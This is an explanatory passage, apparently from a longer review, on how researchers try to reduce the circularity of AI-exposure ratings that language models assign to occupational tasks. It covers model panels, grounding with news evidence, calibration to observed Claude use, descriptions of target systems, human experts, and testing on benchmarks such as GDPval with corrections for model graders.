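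A better test would be whether exposure scores predict AI use among jobs with similar cognitive demands. Henseke and colleagues come close by comparing workers in the same broad occupational class. Higher exposure was associated with more use of AI software but had no clear link with use of automated machinery. When they also accounted for workers' use of other workplace technology, the association with AI software fell from 22.6 to 14.9 percentage points. The remaining association suggests that the ratings capture more than a general divide between digital and manual work. But broad classes mix jobs with different cognitive demands, and workers reported their own AI use.

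If Rai is largely right, the ratings would be too high for mental work that AI does little to speed up, such as chairing a meeting, and too low for manual jobs where AI can help with tasks such as diagnosing a fault from a description. These errors could cancel out, so a plausible average would not rule them out. Rankings would be most reliable when comparing very different jobs, such as paralegals and roofers, and least reliable when comparing office jobs with each other.

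## Ways to reduce or remove the circularity

Researchers have tried to make exposure ratings depend less on one model's assumptions about AI by adding raters, supplying evidence, fitting the scores to records of AI use, describing the target system in detail, changing the question, and asking human experts. Each of these methods still relies partly on judgements about what AI could do. Testing AI on real work replaces much of that judgement with observed results.

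### Panels of models

The simplest remedy is to have models from several companies rate every task and average their ratings. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) did this with inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For about $520 in total, they split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had each model rate every subtask for four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to today's agents.

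The three models ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between pairs, but some gave higher scores than others. OpenAI's model gave the highest average score for the earliest stage and the lowest for agents, while Anthropic's did the reverse, so an index based on OpenAI's model alone would have shown AI's reach growing much less than one based on Anthropic's. Averaging their scores keeps any one model from determining the result, but it does not remove errors that all the models share.

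Counting developers can overstate how independent a panel of models is. In their November paper, Mouchel and colleagues used seven open models from six developers, but three of the seven descend from Alibaba's Qwen models.

A panel can also look more accurate than it is because its averages take many values, whereas a single rater's labels take only three. Without any supplied evidence, the seven models' average ratings separated tasks with recorded Claude use from tasks without it better than GPT-4's 2023 scores did (AUROC 0.813 against 0.766). After the researchers rounded the averages to three values, the panel's AUROC fell to 0.771, which is indistinguishable from GPT-4's. The panel kept a clear advantage only among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed.

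A more varied panel would combine measures built by different methods, which are less likely to share one bias. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro that combined five older exposure measures and gave more weight to the most informative. Together the measures explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, while no single measure predicted it well. But unemployment depends on much besides AI, so a combination that predicts it well may still be a poor measure of what AI can do.

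### Evidence in the prompt

Adding raters does nothing about information that all of them lack. A grounded rating supplies some of it. The November version by Mouchel and colleagues works as follows:

1. The researchers collected more than 32,000 news articles, published between January 2025 and June 2026, and about 21,000 research abstracts. They divided the longer articles into passages, which gave about 176,000 passages in all.
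2. For each task, a search program finds the 40 passages closest in meaning to the occupation and the task, re-ranks them and keeps up to five.
3. The prompt adds six facts about the occupation from O*NET surveys, such as how often workers talk face to face and how responsible they are for other people's safety.
4. The rater model splits the task into two to five subtasks and judges each one.
5. It labels the whole task according to its bottleneck, meaning the part that takes up most of the worker's time.

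The labels follow the 2023 rubric, which also includes E3, for tasks where the time saving depends on AI understanding images. E3 counts for half, like E2.

One task for pest control workers is to record the work they have done. A rater model split this into logging in to a time-tracking system and entering descriptions of the work, found nothing physical in either step, and chose E1. For neuropsychologists who counsel families, the search returned passages about career counselling. The model dismissed them as irrelevant and chose E0, on the grounds that the work had to be done in person. The search found at least one passage for 99.6% of tasks, but as the neuropsychologist example shows, a model can receive evidence and still have to rely on its prior assumptions.

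The researchers ran the panel with and without the evidence to measure its effect, and with and without calibration to Claude use (explained below). In the table, "context" means the passages, survey facts and subtask instructions together. The last column shows the correlation across occupations between exposure scores and how much people use Claude for each occupation's tasks.

| Ratings | Average task score | AUROC for recorded use | Correlation with use |
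|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.348 | 0.766 | 0.640 |
| Panel, no context | 0.465 | 0.813 | 0.602 |
| Panel, context | 0.311 | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Panel, no context, calibrated | 0.377 | 0.821 | 0.635 |
| Panel, context, calibrated | 0.257 | 0.791 | 0.686 |

Context lowered the average score by a third in the uncalibrated panel. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million. But context did not help the models rank tasks by whether people use Claude for them, and the AUROC fell slightly. The correlation across occupations rose, mostly because the gaps between occupations' scores changed, while the order of the occupations matched Claude use about as well as before.

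The lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the true level, and the articles may not have caused the drop. The instructions to break a task into parts make a model look for steps that AI cannot speed up, which could lower its ratings even if it learned nothing from the passages. The researchers acknowledge that settling this would take a test that adds the passages, the survey facts and the instructions one at a time.

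Splitting tasks can raise scores, as it did for all three models Dominski and colleagues tested. But they averaged the subtask ratings by time, while Mouchel and colleagues label a task by its bottleneck, which can give the wrong label. Suppose one part of a task takes 55% of the time, and AI saves 45% of the time on that part and 90% on the rest. The total saving is 65%, so the task is exposed, but the label would be E0 because AI saves less than half the time on the bottleneck. If AI instead saved 60% of the time on the longer part and none on the other, the label would be E1, although the total saving is only 33%.

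Retrieved news could also bring back the hype that grounding is meant to correct. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reporting may be promotional. A second model scored the raters' explanations 4.19 out of 5 for how well the retrieved passages supported them, but an explanation can be faithful to a misleading article. The fall in the average score suggests that hype did not dominate overall. It could still have raised the scores of particular office jobs, because the 47 news outlets lean towards business and technology. They cover physical work much less, so a low score for a manual job may only reflect a lack of reporting on AI in that job.

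The evidence goes out of date. A collection that ends in June 2026 contains nothing about the models released that autumn, although the researchers designed the system to take in new articles and re-rate only the tasks whose passages change. The raters were also small models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, judging much larger systems, and the researchers think this may have made the raters too cautious.

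Better evidence cannot settle how much credit a task should get for software that does not yet exist. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the class that needs such software or in the image class, while the grounded models put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven grounded models assigned E1, the label for tasks AI can do without extra software, more often than GPT-4 had. The comparison between the two indices therefore depends on how much the tasks in those two classes count. The table uses the uncalibrated panel with context.

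| Credit for E2 and E3 | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4 (2023) | Workers above 0.5, grounded panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

### Calibration to observed use

Another way to bring in outside information is to give more weight to the raters whose scores best match what people do. Mouchel and colleagues calculated a weight for each of the seven models by minimising

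Σ ωᵢ (yᵢ − Σ wₘ βᵢₘ)²

Here yᵢ is the measure of Claude use for task i, βᵢₘ is the score that model m gave the task, and wₘ is the model's weight. The model weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. ωᵢ sets how much task i counts.

The method has trouble with tasks that have no recorded use, which are 92% of the total. Suppose AI could halve the time on five of ten tasks, but people use Claude for only one of those five. An accurate model scores the five tasks 1 and the rest 0. A cautious model scores only two of the five 1, including the one people use Claude for. If the target is 1 for use and 0 for no use, the accurate model's scores differ from it on four tasks and the cautious model's on one. The calculation therefore gives the cautious model all the weight, even though it wrongly scored three of the five tasks 0.

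Something similar happened with the real data, where Qwen3 had the lowest average score (0.205, against 0.288 to 0.369 for the others) and received 51% of the weight. Two models received none. Because the result is a weighted average of the models' scores, its mean could never fall below 0.205, about three times the mean of the usage measure. Calibration could therefore only move the index towards Qwen3's scores. When the researchers balanced the numbers of used and unused tasks, Qwen3's weight fell to about 3%, so the 51% is not good evidence that Qwen3 was the best judge.

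The researchers tried to limit this pull by setting ωᵢ lower for an unused task if the models rated it as exposed, meaning that AI could help with it. A missing record then counted for less. They describe this as a deliberate circularity, because the models' ratings partly determine which evidence can correct them. Without the adjustment, Qwen3's weight rose to 61%.

Calibration made the scores match Claude use by occupation slightly better, but it also builds the habits of Claude's users into the index. In the version without context, calibration raised the average exposure of the best-paid fifth of workers from 2.9 to 4.7 times that of the worst-paid fifth. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated index to anyone who wants to know what AI can do rather than where people have adopted it. That seems right, especially since the usage measure also contains a filter based on GPT-4's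 2023 ratings.

### Describing the target system

A rater model may not know which model it is or how recent its information is. The researcher can avoid relying on such knowledge by describing the target system in the prompt. The 2023 rubric did this briefly. Dominski and colleagues wrote a longer description for each of four stages:

| Stage | Abilities include | Limits include | Average occupation score |
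|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before ChatGPT | Sorting data, forecasting, reading scanned text | Cannot write coherent text | 12 |
| Chatbots | Drafting, summarising, writing code | Weak beyond a few steps of reasoning, no tools | 27 |
| Reasoning models | Long chains of analysis, criticising their own work | A person must frame each task | 36 |
| AI agents | Using software for hours or days | Errors build up over long tasks | 45 |

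For each subtask, the rater estimates how much time AI would save (A), whether AI could complete the work alone (B) and whether a person would keep an advantage (C). The researchers average these answers over the task's subtasks, weighted by time, and combine them as

score = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

If AI would save 60% of a task's time and could complete 50% of it alone, and people keep an advantage on 40%, the score is (60 + 50 + (100 − 40)) / 3, or about 57. Only the first of these figures, the time saved, resembles exposure defined as a time saving.

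With this method, a model can rate systems older or newer than itself without having to identify them. Adding a stage requires only a new description. However, the rising averages are weak evidence that the raters recognised progress, because the researchers instructed them in the prompt never to score a later stage lower than an earlier one, and corrected any answers that broke this rule.

The descriptions also replace some of the model's beliefs about AI with the researchers' own. According to the text on agents, they cannot build trust or replace work that requires a professional licence, which largely settles how a rater will judge some of the work of nurses and lawyers. The text also names Claude as an example, and one of the raters is a Claude model, so it may still favour its own maker. All three raters read the same text, but it lists abilities and not how many minutes they would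 save, and the raters still disagreed most about how much agents add.

Dominski and colleagues also subtract each occupation's score for the earliest stage from its score for agents, which removes some errors without requiring an estimate of their size. If a rater overrates an office job by 20 points at both stages, the error cancels, but it remains if hype about agents raises only the later score.

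They compared the scores with how many workers in 141 occupations reported using generative AI. The score for agents had a correlation of 0.57 with reported use, while the change in score between the two stages had a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that subtraction removes something unhelpful, though workers' reports also contain errors. The change from chatbots to reasoning models had the highest correlation, at 0.77. But the 2023 scores reached 0.73 when E2 counted in full, so the best result from the elaborate descriptions was only slightly better.

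### Asking about the task instead of current AI

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* goes further by asking how easily a developer could train an AI system to do a task. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and receives rewards for good results. Physical tasks score zero. For the others, the eight properties that raters score from 1 to 10 include whether software can imitate the setting and how quickly feedback arrives, as well as whether someone can check the result. With S as the average of the eight scores, the index is

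(S − 1) / 9 × 100

so an average of 6.4 gives an index of 60.

Some of these judgements need little knowledge of AI. For example, a model with old information could correctly judge whether someone can check a payroll against the records. But the rubric also covers recent advances, such as using AI to grade work during training, and the rater still sees only a short description of the task. The researchers acknowledge that their raters may share biases with GPT-4's 2023 scores.

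Across occupations, the index had a correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's β scores and 0.854 with the human β scores. When the researchers left out physical tasks, the correlations fell to 0.379 and −0.102. Much of the agreement had come from physical work, which scores low under both methods.

The two indexes measure different things, so their weak agreement on digital work doesn't mean that either is wrong. Power plant operators score high on the new index, because instruments immediately show the results of their decisions, but low on exposure to language models. Chief executives and musicians show the opposite pattern. The new question may be better for predicting which work AI developers will automate next, but its answers can't be used to correct an estimate of how much time AI saves now.

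### Human experts

People who do a job know things about it that a rater model cannot learn from one line of text, such as what happens when a figure is wrong. Lund and colleagues describe a survey by Shao and colleagues that covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations. About 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over and how much human involvement they preferred, and the study paired their answers with separate assessments of what AI could do. It is sensible to separate the two questions, because knowing a job well does not make someone a good judge of what AI can do.

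Using human experts as raters avoids errors peculiar to language models, such as a model favoring its own maker. But the experts may still share the public's beliefs about AI, and METR's 2025 trial and Yu and colleagues' study suggest that experience may not be enough to correct them.

The choice of tasks can also bias a human check. While developing their index, Mouchel and colleagues asked four people and three large language models to choose between their labels and the older ones. They later decided not to count the results as evidence, partly because they had favoured tasks that were easy to judge and on which their own label had a visible advantage. They propose a fairer test in which people who have worked in the occupations judge a random sample of disputed tasks, using a method fixed in advance.

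### Testing AI on real work

Tests of AI on professional work now make it possible to partly compare exposure scores with evidence, which addresses some of Equitable Growth's objection that no such comparison can yet be made. These tests avoid the circularity because their results depend on what the AI system produces, not on any model's estimate of what the system could produce.

GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues used to estimate how much time GPT-5 saves experts, is one of the broadest benchmarks. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which cover most of the activities that official statistics list for those occupations. In October 2025, the researchers reported that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work, and that performance had been improving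 roughly linearly. Models also did better with more reasoning, more background information and better supporting software. The description of the target system in an exposure rating should therefore include the amount of reasoning, the background information and the supporting software as well as the model.

Those results are more than a year old and predate the GPT-6 models. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2.1, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists outside the company's main index. Performance measures also need frequent updating, as the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index illustrates.

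The main obstacle to replacing exposure ratings with such tests is their limited coverage. GDPval covers 44 occupations, about 5% of the 923 that O*NET now describes in detail. Only 220 of its tasks have been released, an average of five per occupation, which is too few to score a single occupation reliably. If a model can do half of an occupation's tasks, there is a 37.5% chance that it can do at most one or at least four of five chosen at random. By chance, one of two equally exposed occupations could therefore look barely exposed and the other highly exposed.

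Some benchmark designers do not want broader coverage. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against choosing occupations by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's economic value will be concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at the start of November 2026. Three weeks later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, and described the benchmark's 206 tasks. Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the best models, but an economist comparing insurance clerks with lawyers needs results for both occupations.

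Harder tests also take more work to build as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how much better a new model is.

### Comparing ratings with results

Even a small set of tests could show how far exposure ratings can be trusted elsewhere. A researcher could take the occupations in GDPval and estimate

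measured saving = a + b × exposure rating + error

If the ratings were accurate and used the same scale as the measurements, the intercept a would be near 0 and the slope b near 1. If the ratings were based on a 50% threshold, the researcher would first need to convert them, or could instead record the share of tasks on which AI saved at least half the time. A value of b near 0 would mean that the ratings did not identify the occupations where AI helps most.

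With only 44 occupations, the answer would be imprecise. A correlation of 0.5 between ratings and results would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.69, even if the measurements for each occupation were perfect. The researcher would need workers' times as well as success rates, ideally from randomised trials like METR's.

A weaker check is to compare models' benchmark results with how much they are used. According to a December 2026 Newsroom America summary, OpenAI found that benchmark improvements were associated with faster growth in business use of its models. This is some evidence that the benchmarks measure something customers value, but it doesn't show whether exposure ratings are right.

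### When a model does the grading

Expert graders are expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues also provide a public service that grades the 220 released tasks automatically. Using a model as the grader reintroduces some of the circularity. The grader has an advantage over an exposure rater because it can examine a finished spreadsheet or legal memo instead of imagining one. But it may miss the mistakes the tested model made, or give higher grades to work in a familiar style.

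If p is the share of work that is actually good enough, s the share of good work that the grader passes and f the share of bad work that it passes, the measured success rate is

m = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 40% of a model's work is good enough in both accounting and engineering, and the grader passes 95% of the good work in each field. If it also passes 30% of the bad accounting work, the measured success rate in accounting is 56%. If it passes only 5% of the bad engineering work, the measured rate in engineering is 41%. The grader's errors make accounting look much more exposed, although the model does equally well in both fields.

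Human experts can correct this by grading a random sample from each occupation, which gives estimates of s and f. The researcher can then calculate

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Experts can grade a sample of the same answers as a model grader to measure its error rates, which can then be used to correct its scores. If the grader passes 56% of accounting answers overall, including 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, the true share of correct answers is (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 40%. The correction works only if the experts are right and the sample is large enough. It also has to be repeated for new models, whose mistakes may be harder for the same grader to notice.

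### Remedies and sources of error

The table shows how each remedy affects four sources of error. "Shared beliefs" means hype or pessimism about AI that most raters have absorbed.

| Remedy | One rater's quirks | Old information about AI | Shared beliefs | Misjudging the work or the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of models | Reduces | Leaves if all are out of date | Leaves | Leaves what the models share |
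| Evidence in the prompt | Reduces some | Reduces, up to the latest article | May reduce or add | May reduce, but the bottleneck rule can mislead |
| Calibration to use | Favours cautious raters | May reduce | May reduce, but adds one platform's habits | Leaves |
| Description of the target system | Leaves | Reduces | Adds the researchers' beliefs | Leaves |
| Change between stages | Cancels if constant | Leaves | Cancels if constant | Cancels if constant |
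| Reinforcement-learning question | Leaves | Reduces | May reduce | Does not measure time saved |
| Human experts | Replaces with human quirks | Depends on the expert | May leave | Reduces errors about the job |
| Real work, graded by experts | Removes the rater model | Removes, until the test is out of date | Mostly removes | Removes only if researchers time workers |
| Real work, graded by a model | Leaves the grader's | Mostly removes | May return through grading | Removes only if researchers time workers and check the grading |
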